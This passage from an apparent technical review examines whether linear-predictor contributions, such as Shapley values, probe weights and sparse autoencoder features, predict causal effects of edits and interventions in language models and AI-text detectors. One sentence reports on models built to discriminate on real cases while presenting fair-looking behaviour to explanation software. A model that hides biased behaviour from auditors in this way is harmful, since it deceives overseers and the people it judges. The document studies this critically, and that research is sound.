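For the same reason, we can learn little about the world from the result. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales. Raising the sales figure raises the prediction, but selling more ice cream doesn't cause drownings. They prove that, under strict conditions, changing an input does identify a direct cause of the outcome. Among other things, the inputs must include every direct cause and no effects of the outcome, and the model must match the probabilities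 in the data exactly. A model that predicts ticket sales from reviews would not meet these conditions, because a film's advertising budget also affects sales and isn't in the review.

### The case for conditioning

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the conditional formula for a linear model with two inputs that have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The share of input 1 is

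w₁x₁ + (ρ/2)(w₂x₁ − w₁x₂)

If w₁ is 0, input 1 still gets ρw₂x₁/2. Rozenfeld considers this a fundamental flaw, because it treats correlation as if it were causation.

Other researchers want to give credit to inputs that the model does not use. Kumar and colleagues describe the argument that this can expose a proxy. For example, a lender's model may never receive an applicant's race but still rely on a neighbourhood that reveals it. Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and they test each case.

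In one study, researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict whether borrowers would default. They then set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average, one at a time, up to ten. Ranking the inputs by marginal Shapley values lowered the predicted log-odds of default much faster than ranking them by conditional ones. Arithmetic guarantees this result, because each step removes exactly one centred contribution, so starting with the largest must lower the score fastest.

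Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes by their scores. Ranking by conditional values found more of the 40 genes than ranking by marginal values. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group, while conditional values spread the credit over the group. Marginal values also did better with an added ridge penalty, which spread the model's weights over the group.

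The same spreading would help with the nearly identical praise and enthusiasm features from the previous section, whose contributions for one text ranged from −0.63 to +2.60 across three sets of weights. If both features average zero, Rozenfeld's formula gives each of them between 0.95 and 1.12 for all three sets. These scores better reflect how the features are associated with the outcome, but they no longer show how much the prediction would change if only one feature changed.

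Conditional values are also hard to compute. Kumar and colleagues note that an exact calculation with d inputs requires 2ᵈ distributions, which is impractical for an embedding with 768 dimensions. Researchers therefore have to make assumptions about how the inputs vary together. The shares also depend on which inputs are included. Adding an exact copy of one input changes the shares of the others, even if the predictions stay the same.

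According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used Shapley software use the marginal version by default. For a linear predictor, the marginal version gives the centred contributions.

### Inputs that never occur

Kumar and colleagues also object to interventions, because changing one input alone can create combinations that never occur. Suppose a model's third input is always the product of the first two. If we change only the third, the model must predict on a case unlike any in its training data, and that prediction may not show how the model treats real cases. They cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the unrealistic ones that explanation software generates, so that the explanations look fair. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*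 (2026) repeats the objection and lists SHAP among the methods it affects.

Hooker and Mentch (2019) show in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that the problem requires both correlated inputs and a flexible model. They simulated an outcome as a weighted sum of ten inputs, two of them strongly correlated. They measured each input's importance by shuffling its values among the cases and checking how much worse the predictions became. In random forests and neural networks, the two correlated inputs ranked above three others with the same true weight, and often above one with a larger weight. In linear models, the ranking was correct.

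A linear model avoids the problem with impossible inputs because its score changes by the same amount for each unit change in an input, even in regions with no data. Rozenfeld makes a weaker defence of interventions in general, arguing that impossible inputs are a practical difficulty caused by sparse data and poor extrapolation and don't make the approach wrong in principle.

Part of the objection still applies to linear predictors, though, because of their weights. If enthusiasm rises by 1 and praise stays the same, the score changes by +0.5, −0.3 or +1.2, depending on which of the three sets of weights we got. Each number is exactly right for its own predictor, but the training texts contained almost no evidence about what happens when enthusiasm changes alone.

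### Swapping and deleting words

People can change coordinate 1 of a review's embedding only by editing the review's words, and an edit usually changes every coordinate at once. There may be no edit that changes only one.

With averaged static vectors, replacing a token that has vector e with one that has vector e′ changes the score by

w·(e′ − e) / n

When one token replaces another, the score changes by the new token's contribution minus the old one's, so contributions predict the effect of a swap exactly. Suppose we replace "charming" with "dull", whose vector is (−2, 4). The contribution of "charming" was +7/3 and that of "dull" is −8/3, so the score falls by 5, from 1 to −4. Dimension 1 accounts for 4 points of the fall and dimension 2 for the other point.

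Deleting a word is less simple, because we then divide the remaining vectors by n − 1 instead of n. The table shows the effect of deleting each word of "slow but charming" in turn.

| Deleted word | Its contribution | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | −1 | 3 | +2 |
| but | −1/3 | 2 | +1 |
| charming | +7/3 | −2 | −3 |

Removing "slow" raises the score from 1 to 3, although its contribution was only −1. Taking away the −1 leaves 2 points, and these grow by half because two words now share the average instead of three. The general formula for the change is

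(z − b − w·e) / (n − 1)

where w·e is the score the deleted word would have as a text of its own, without the intercept. The sign of the change therefore depends on whether the word scores above or below the whole text, not on whether its contribution is positive. Suppose "pleasant" has the vector (1, 1). The text "pleasant charming" scores 4, and "pleasant" contributes +0.5 of that. Deleting it raises the score to 7, because "charming" scores 7 alone. Mild praise can hold back a very favourable review.

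Long texts have the same problem, because the effect of deleting a word shrinks with the length of the text, just as its contribution does. Within one text, however, contributions always rank words correctly by the effect of deleting them. Removing the word with the highest contribution lowers the score most, or raises it least.

The effects of deletions aren't additive either. Deleting "slow" adds 2 points and deleting "but" adds 1, but deleting both leaves only "charming" and adds 6. If the predictor sums static vectors instead of averaging them, deleting a word always subtracts exactly its contribution.

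With contextual vectors, even the formula for swaps fails, because changing one word also changes the vectors of the others. In the earlier "not good" example, the position of "not" contributed 0, yet deleting the word raised the score by 7. The most reliable way to find an edit's effect is to make the edit and run the encoder again, which usually takes little compute.

### Accounting for an edit afterwards

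Once we have the vectors of both the old and the new text, we can split the change in score exactly. Each dimension accounts for its weight times the amount it moved:

z(new) − z(old) = Σⱼ wⱼ(xⱼ(new) − xⱼ(old))

To predict the change, we also have to know how far each dimension will move, and we can't work that out from its weight or its current contribution.

In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) used this split to study rewording. They trained two linear predictors to classify prompts as safe or harmful, using sparse autoencoder features from the language models Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then added irrelevant context to the prompts, changed their format or made small edits, without changing the request. These edits changed between 4.2% and 9.5% of the classifications.

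The features with the largest weights each changed the score by an average of 0.110 points on Gemma and 0.188 on Llama. Mei and Ma also picked features that had moved consistently in earlier rewordings of the same kind, without looking at the weights. On new rewordings, these changed the score more, by 0.240 points each on Gemma and 0.370 on Llama. At least for these two predictors, trying a few similar edits is therefore a better way to find the important features than reading the weights. Mei and Ma didn't test whether contributions to the original score would have done as well.

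### Rewriting a text to remove one feature

*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether contributions predict the effects of editing. Its detectors classify a text as written by a person or an AI. A language model, Gemma 2 2B, processes the text, and SAEs at four of its layers turn its internal vectors into features. The detector keeps each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, and a logistic regression with a lasso penalty takes a weighted sum of these values.

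Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, described each feature in words, then used the description to predict how active the feature would be in 50 texts. Dugan and colleagues tested the detectors with all the features, and again with only those whose predicted activity had a rank correlation above 0.7 with their real activity.

They made three versions of the detector. One used the published Gemma model and SAEs unchanged, one retrained the SAEs on texts from the detection task, and one retrained the model as well. They tested all three on a mixed collection of texts and on peer reviews of scientific papers, where the AI-written reviews came from GPT-4o. The test had five steps:

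1. Take 500 human-written and 500 AI-written texts from each collection.
2. Choose up to 50 active features in each text and compute how much the log-odds of AI authorship would fall if the feature were zero. In a linear model, this is the feature's raw contribution.
3. Give Gemini the feature's description and ask it to rewrite the text so that only this feature disappears.
4. Run the detector on the rewritten text and record how much the log-odds fall.
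5. Average both numbers over the texts for each feature, and compare them across features.

Each version of the detector needed 16,000 to 40,000 rewrites per collection. Dugan and colleagues expected the two numbers to be equal if the explanations were faithful.

Features with larger contributions tended to have larger effects when Gemini removed them from the text. With and without the filter on descriptions, the rank correlation between contribution and effect was 0.36 to 0.62 on the mixed texts and 0.69 to 0.81 on the peer reviews. Contribution and effect had the same sign for 60% to 81% of features on the mixed texts and 89% to 99% on the reviews. The table gives the results for the well-described features. A shift of 1 means a feature's activation changed by as much as its average value in the training texts.

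| | Rank correlation | Same sign | Shift in targeted feature | Average shift in other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed texts, unchanged | 0.41 | 60% | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Mixed texts, SAEs retrained | 0.54 | 81% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Mixed texts, model and SAEs retrained | 0.62 | 73% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Peer reviews, unchanged | 0.81 | 89% | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Peer reviews, SAEs retrained | 0.80 | 92% | 0.55 | 0.12 |
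| Peer reviews, model and SAEs retrained | 0.80 | 99% | 0.74 | 0.14 |

These correlations compare only the order of the features, not the sizes of the effects. If three features contribute 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 points and removing them changes the score by 1, 5 and 40, the rank correlation is a perfect 1. In this experiment, the sizes often differed a lot. Dugan and colleagues list the 18 well-described features they targeted most often in peer reviews, six for each version of the detector. The score moved in the predicted direction for all 18, but for 14 of them the rewrite changed it by more than twice the contribution.

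One feature responds to the word "paper". It lowered the log-odds of AI authorship by 0.22, and editing the text to remove it raised them by 0.23, almost exactly as predicted. Another feature responds to capital letters at the start of sentences. It lowered the log-odds by only 0.02, but removing it raised them by 0.33. Removing a sentence's opening usually requires rewriting the sentence, which changes many other features.

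The other features shift only a little on average, but there are many of them. In the peer-review detector with a retrained model, about 50 well-described features contribute to a typical score. If the other 49 each shift by 0.14, their shifts add up to almost 7, compared with 0.74 for the targeted feature. Many of these shifts will cancel or have little weight, but together they can easily outweigh the intended change.

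On the mixed texts, the rewrites often failed to remove the feature. One punctuation feature raised the log-odds of AI authorship by 0.37, so removing it should have lowered them, but the rewrites raised them by a further 0.12. The feature had shifted by only 0.01, and the other features by 0.22 on average. Such a failure is weak evidence about whether the contribution was right, because Gemini didn't remove the feature. Dugan and colleagues attribute the weaker results on mixed texts to features of this kind, since a rewrite that keeps the meaning can rarely remove full stops. Results were also better for features with better descriptions. In one peer-review detector, the correlation rose from 0.78 for the quarter of features with the lowest description scores to 0.87 for the quarter with the highest.

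The correlations compare averages over many texts, so they also don't show how well a contribution predicts the effect of editing one particular text. A student accused of using AI would want to know this about their own essay.

### Correcting for the rewriter

A language model that rewrites a text may make it look more AI-written, which is a concern when that is what the score measures. If every rewrite did this, the sign would be correct for any feature that points towards a human author, whether or not its contribution was accurate. Of the 18 peer-review features above, 14 point towards a human author. The other four also had the correct sign, so this effect can't fully explain the agreement, but it may have inflated it.

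Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrate the problem with a reward model that scored film reviews. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel. They then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it began with a consonant instead of a vowel, or the reverse, and to change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typing errors, so comparing the originals with the rewrites made it look as if beginning with a vowel lowered a review's score.

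Their solution is to rewrite each text twice, first changing the property and then changing it back, and to compare the two rewrites. In one example, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the first rewrite and stayed at −5.6 after the second, so the starting letter had no effect. The average estimated effect across all the reviews stayed close to zero no matter how many errors the researchers added.

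The same correction would suit the AI-text detectors. Gemini could remove a feature and then put it back, so both texts in the comparison came from Gemini. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works if the rewriter's side effects are the same when it removes a property as when it adds it, and if they add to the score independently of that property. The first condition may not hold for some features of AI writing. For example, turning a numbered list into prose probably changes more of the wording than turning the prose back into a list.

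## From predicting a language model's behaviour to explaining it

When a linear predictor forecasts a studied model's behaviour, editing a prompt has separate effects on the predictor's score and on what the studied model does. Contributions can be very misleading about the studied model because the predictor learned from prompts in which many things varied together.

### Polite prompts and refusals

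Suppose a researcher sends a chatbot 200 risky prompts and 200 harmless ones. The chatbot refuses 80% of the risky prompts and 10% of the harmless ones, whether or not the wording is polite. But people who want something risky tend to ask politely, so 75% of the risky prompts are polite, compared with 25% of the harmless ones.

| Refused | Polite | Not polite |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 120 of 150 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
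| Harmless | 5 of 50 (10%) | 15 of 150 (10%) |
| All | 125 of 200 (62.5%) | 55 of 200 (27.5%) |

A logistic model that uses only politeness gives it a weight of 1.48, which multiplies the odds of a refusal by about 4.4. This is fine for forecasting, because polite prompts in this collection are refused more often, but adding "please" to a prompt would not change its odds of refusal. Politeness and refusal are associated because risk, a confounder, is related to both.

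If the researcher gives the model a second feature that records risk accurately, the weight on politeness falls to zero. Suppose instead that the feature comes from a detector that classifies 80% of prompts correctly, whether or not they are polite. The chatbot refuses polite prompts about 25 percentage points more often than other prompts, both among those the detector flags as risky and among those it doesn't. Without the detector the gap was 35 points, so a fairly good detector removes less than a third of the false effect. Text embeddings also record risk imperfectly, so "please" could get a positive token contribution even though the predictor has access to the rest of the prompt.

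The most reliable solution is an experiment. The researcher writes a polite and a blunt version of each of the 400 prompts and tosses a coin to decide which one to send. The polite and blunt groups then contain about the same share of risky prompts, and the chatbot refuses about 45% of each. The researcher can also send both versions in separate conversations, which allows a more precise comparison within each pair. The edits must change only the politeness, which is hard to guarantee if a language model writes them.

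*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) studied false refusals, where a model declines a harmless task. The researchers varied the persona and wording of the prompts, then used logistic regression to measure how much each mattered. When asked to judge offensiveness, models tended to refuse more if the instructions didn't force them to answer, and Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time under those instructions. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, the wording made little or no difference. Because the researchers chose the wordings, we can attribute these differences to wording much more safely than if users had written the prompts.

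Sometimes only old conversations are available. The researcher can then compare polite and other prompts at each level of risk r, and average the differences:

effect = Σᵣ P(r) × [P(refusal | polite, r) − P(refusal | not polite, r)]

In the example, this gives 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.8) + 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.1) = 0, which is correct. But the result is only an estimate of an effect under certain assumptions:

- The researcher has accurately measured everything that creates a non-causal link between politeness and refusal.
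- Every level of risk includes both polite prompts and others.
- Politeness doesn't affect any of the variables used for adjustment. If polite prompts are longer and the chatbot refuses long prompts more often, comparing only prompts of equal length would hide a real effect of politeness.

A researcher can't tell from the conversations alone whether the list of confounders is complete. For instance, a chatbot might be responding to earlier messages from the user that the researcher doesn't have.

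### Information that a model doesn't use

Probes can have this problem too, even though their inputs come from inside the studied model. For example, a chatbot's vectors could encode both the risk and the politeness of a prompt, and a probe could use both to predict refusals even if only risk affects them.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Amnesic Probing* to test whether a model uses a property by removing it from the model's vectors and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. They applied the method to BERT to answer questions such as whether it needs a word's part of speech to predict words. They found no correlation between how well an ordinary probe could read a property and how important that property was for the task.

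Later studies have found similar gaps. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) followed 12 properties, such as parts of speech and names, through the training of two Pythia models. Probe performance usually kept rising, but the sensitivity of the model's prediction error to the same directions often peaked and then fell, and for some properties it peaked several times. The gap also differs between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that directions encoding which broader concept a term belongs to fairly strongly influenced the word predictions of two Llama models. In Qwen3 14B, the relation was often readable, but such directions influenced predictions only weakly.

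Part of the problem is how researchers fit probes. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that a probe without a penalty can put most of its weight on directions in which the vectors hardly vary. If we use axes along which the vectors' coordinates are uncorrelated, ridge regression gives each axis the weight

w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the covariance between that coordinate and the target, s² is the coordinate's variance, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Take one axis with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, and another with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, which could easily be an accident of the sample. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10. With λ/n = 0.1, they are 0.24 and 0.01. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances, so the probe's direction moves from the filter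 towards the pattern.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with the birth years of 8,000 people born in the 20th century. They replaced the component of one person's vector along the probe's direction with another person's, and checked whether the model's prediction moved to the other person's decade of birth. They also trained a direction to make these swaps work.

| | Variance in birth year left unexplained | Typical error after the swap |
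|---|---|---|
| No swap | | 3.7 decades |
| Probe without a penalty | 7% | 3.7 decades |
| Ridge probe | 25% | 2.7 decades |
| Direction trained on swaps | 69% | 2.5 decades |

The probe that read birth years best had no useful effect on the predictions. Its 7% is optimistic, because Emneby and colleagues measured it on the same people they had used to fit the probe. But they found the same pattern in a small transformer where they could fit the probe to every possible input of up to eight tokens, so sampling noise can't be the whole explanation. People's vectors also differ little along the probe's direction, so a swap barely changes them. The test shows that ordinary variation along this direction hardly matters, but a much larger change might still have an effect.

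Emneby and colleagues tried many strengths for the ridge penalty and kept the one that worked best in the swaps. Beyond a certain point, stronger penalties made the swaps less effective.

### Removing features from a model

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the features that contribute to a probe's score also affect the model's answers. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer incorrectly when judging whether factual statements were true, and studied a probe for truth fitted to its internal vectors. They split the probe's weight vector w over the features of a sparse autoencoder, giving each feature the value w·d, where d is the feature's direction. They also ranked the features by how strongly a small change in each one affected the model's choice between "True" and "False".

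The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 features, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Tiwari and colleagues then removed features from the model's vectors and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 of the shared features flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

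The shared features had an advantage partly because the researchers had selected them for their influence on the answer. The advantage was also smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, shared features flipped 12% of answers and probe-only features flipped 9%.

Tiwari and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing 16 features to remove. Removing the 16 with the largest w·d flipped 6.1% of answers. Choosing them by both w·d and how active each feature was, the two quantities that make up a contribution, raised this to 17.6%. Contributions were therefore a much better guide to the model's behaviour than weights, though more than four-fifths of the answers still stayed the same.

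A feature can influence the output without being necessary for it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Some sparse autoencoder features were strongly active when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one of them lowered the logit difference (the log-odds of the right name against the repeated one) by an average of 0.67 on sentences with that answer, which roughly halves the odds. Other sentences were essentially unaffected.

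Removing 15 of these features together lowered GPT-2's average logit difference from 3.71 to 3.33, or from odds of about 41 to 1 in favour of the right name to about 28 to 1, but the model still preferred that name in 98.4% of sentences. Munigety concludes that GPT-2 has redundant ways to find the name. This is plausible, but removing 15 features is a weaker test than it seems, because each feature matters mainly for its own name and most of the 15 were probably irrelevant to any given sentence.

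The most distinctive features weren't the most influential. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when Sid was the right answer as when he was the repeated name, and removing it caused a drop of 0.34. The feature for "Jane" had a ratio of only 19, but removing it caused a drop of 1.16. Across ten features, the correlation between this ratio and the effect of removal was −0.56, but ten features are too few to establish a general rule.

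The features' influence also depended on the wording. Munigety changed the sentences to the form "After Mary and Tom arrived at the store, it was Tom who handed a drink to". The features were still strongly active and identified the names perfectly, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For "Sid", it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. A predictor built on these features would still have predicted well, but its contributions would have been a worse guide to what GPT-2 was using.

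Some interventions confirm what a feature appears to represent. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) removed features for plural nouns from the small model Pythia-70M, which then continued phrases such as "the men in the park" with singular verbs. Only some of the features that marked plural nouns affected the verb. The corresponding features for singular nouns had less effect, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default.

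Removing a readable direction can also have the opposite effect from the one expected. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied an early stage in the training of Pythia 160M, when the model usually chose the repeated name in sentences like Munigety's. It chose the right one of the two names only 31.7% of the time. A linear probe could read a direction in the model's vectors that recorded whether a name had already appeared. Accuracy fell steadily to 23.0% as Dahiya and Blondin subtracted more of this direction, whereas it should have risen if the direction had caused the mistakes. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

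They found a better explanation in 21 attention heads, which move information between positions. When they replaced the heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name, the logit difference improved by 0.80. When they changed which name the heads read at its first mention, the heads began to support the new name. This is good evidence that the heads were copying the name and that this contributed to the mistake.

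### When a direction can change the output

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, offer a general account of why some readable directions have little effect. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability it gives to words associated with the concept. If one pushes an internal vector slightly in some direction, this probability changes by approximately

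capacity × responsiveness × alignment

**Capacity** is how much the push changes the model's output. Most directions have little capacity. In the four models Shafran and Geva tested, sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 23 to 47 directions, or roughly 1% of the dimensions.

**Responsiveness** is how easily the concept's probability can change in the current context. It equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the concept's current probability. If q is 0.2, responsiveness is 0.4, and if q is 0.0001, it is only 0.01. It is therefore very hard to make a model mention something out of place.

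**Alignment** is the correlation between the concept's words and the changes the push causes in the scores of all possible next words. If the alignment is negative, the push makes the concept less likely.

The formula follows from calculus for very small pushes, so experiments are needed to show whether it is useful for larger ones. Shafran and Geva applied pushes for 50 concepts in 16,000 passages of web text and compared the top and bottom quarters of cases for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it.

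They also fitted probes that could use only the 128 directions with the most capacity for each concept. Median accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but pushing the models along these probes' directions worked 17% to 118% better, depending on the model. Often, though, the new probes did about as well as the difference between the average vectors with and without the concept, an estimate of the concept's pattern.

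Shafran and Geva found that the direction that best promoted a concept in one passage kept at most 40% of its alignment when used in another. A probe uses the same weights for every text, so even if its contributions matched the causal effects in one context, they would often be wrong in another.

### Limits of interventions

Interventions can mislead too. In one experiment on Pythia 160M, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the model's vectors at the second mention of the repeated name with vectors from a sentence that had a different name there. The logit difference rose by 0.95, but random vectors of the same length raised it by 0.92, so nearly all the improvement came from destroying the old information rather than adding the new name. Vectors from another sentence can also introduce a rival name, so they used averages over many sentences to test the attention heads.

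Removing a feature may have no effect even if the model was using it, because another part of the network may supply the same information. An effect may also be limited to the kind of text tested, as with Munigety's name features.

Searching for the place to intervene raises a more fundamental difficulty. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examine a common test of whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Researchers look for a way to translate the network's internal vectors into the algorithm's variables, then check whether changing a variable has the same effect in both. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a translation that passes this test exists for any network and any algorithm if translations are allowed to be flexible enough. In language models with random parameters, they found translations that passed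 the test perfectly for a task of choosing between two names, even though such models can't do the task.

Restricting the translation to linear functions avoids this problem, and linear probes already meet this restriction. However, the conclusions then depend on the network storing the information linearly, which it doesn't always do.

### Relabelling human feedback

Researchers can also intervene earlier, on the data from which a model learns. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, did this with datasets in which people chose the better of two answers to a prompt. Developers use such choices to train chatbots and reward models. The method extends HypotheSAEs to pairs of texts:

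1. Embed both answers, subtract one vector from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It had 32 features, of which about four were active for each pair.
2. Ask a language model to describe each feature from five pairs in which it is strongly active. Keep the description only if it predicts the feature's values in 300 other pairs significantly better than chance.
3. Fit a logistic regression for each feature that predicts which answer people chose, controlling for the difference in length:

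P(first answer chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β is the weight of interest. To make β easier to interpret, Movva and colleagues convert it to a change in the predicted share of comparisons that an answer wins.

They applied the method to seven datasets. A logistic model using all the features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. For one dataset, they also compared the features with the reasons people had written for their choices. At least one of the active features matched the stated reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for four random inactive features.

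The features showed that the preferred behaviour differs between datasets. In LMArena, where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF.

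These weights are still associations in observed data, with length as the only control. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a 34-point lower win rate. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was usually irrelevant to what the user had asked. Relevance is therefore a likely confounder, as risk was in the refusal example. Dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

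An average weight can also have the wrong sign for some people. Participants in the same dataset generally preferred lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% preferred paragraphs. Giving each person their own weight for this feature improved predictions of their later choices by only about one point of AUC.

Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure the features affect people's choices, but they point out that a model can learn a feature from the data whether or not it caused those choices. A reward model trained on the sustainability examples might penalise the topic even when a user asks about it.

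They tested the influence of the data by relabelling some of it. In LMArena, they took the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. These typically contained a correct refusal of a harmful request and an unsafe answer that the user had preferred. They swapped the labels of up to 1,000 such pairs so that the refusal counted as better, then trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B. On the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would give 25%, its accuracy rose from 8.9% with the original labels to 46.2% with 1,000 swapped. Its accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

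This is causal evidence about the training data, because the researchers changed the labels and measured the result. The labels on a small set of pairs strongly affected how the reward model judged safety, and the feature was good enough to find them. Swapping a label both removes an example that favours the unsafe answer and adds one that favours the refusal, so the gain of 37 points combines the two effects. Deleting the pairs might have helped less. The researchers tested only a reward model, so a chatbot trained with it might improve by a different amount.

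The retraining does not show why people chose the unsafe answers. They may have disliked refusals, wanted the harmful content, or reacted to something else that differed between the answers. After controlling for refusals, Movva and colleagues still found that answers avoiding sexual content did worse, so refusal was not the only thing that mattered.

The experiment also doesn't test individual contribution scores. The weight β was used to choose the feature, and the feature's values to choose which pairs to relabel, but the result would have been the same if β had been half as large. Suppose the refusal feature contributes −2 points to the predictor's score for one pair of answers. To find out whether the refusal made that answer lose the user's vote, researchers would have to show people versions of the answer that differ only in whether it refuses. To find out whether the refusal lowers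 the trained reward model's score by a similar amount, they would have to score the same versions with that model.
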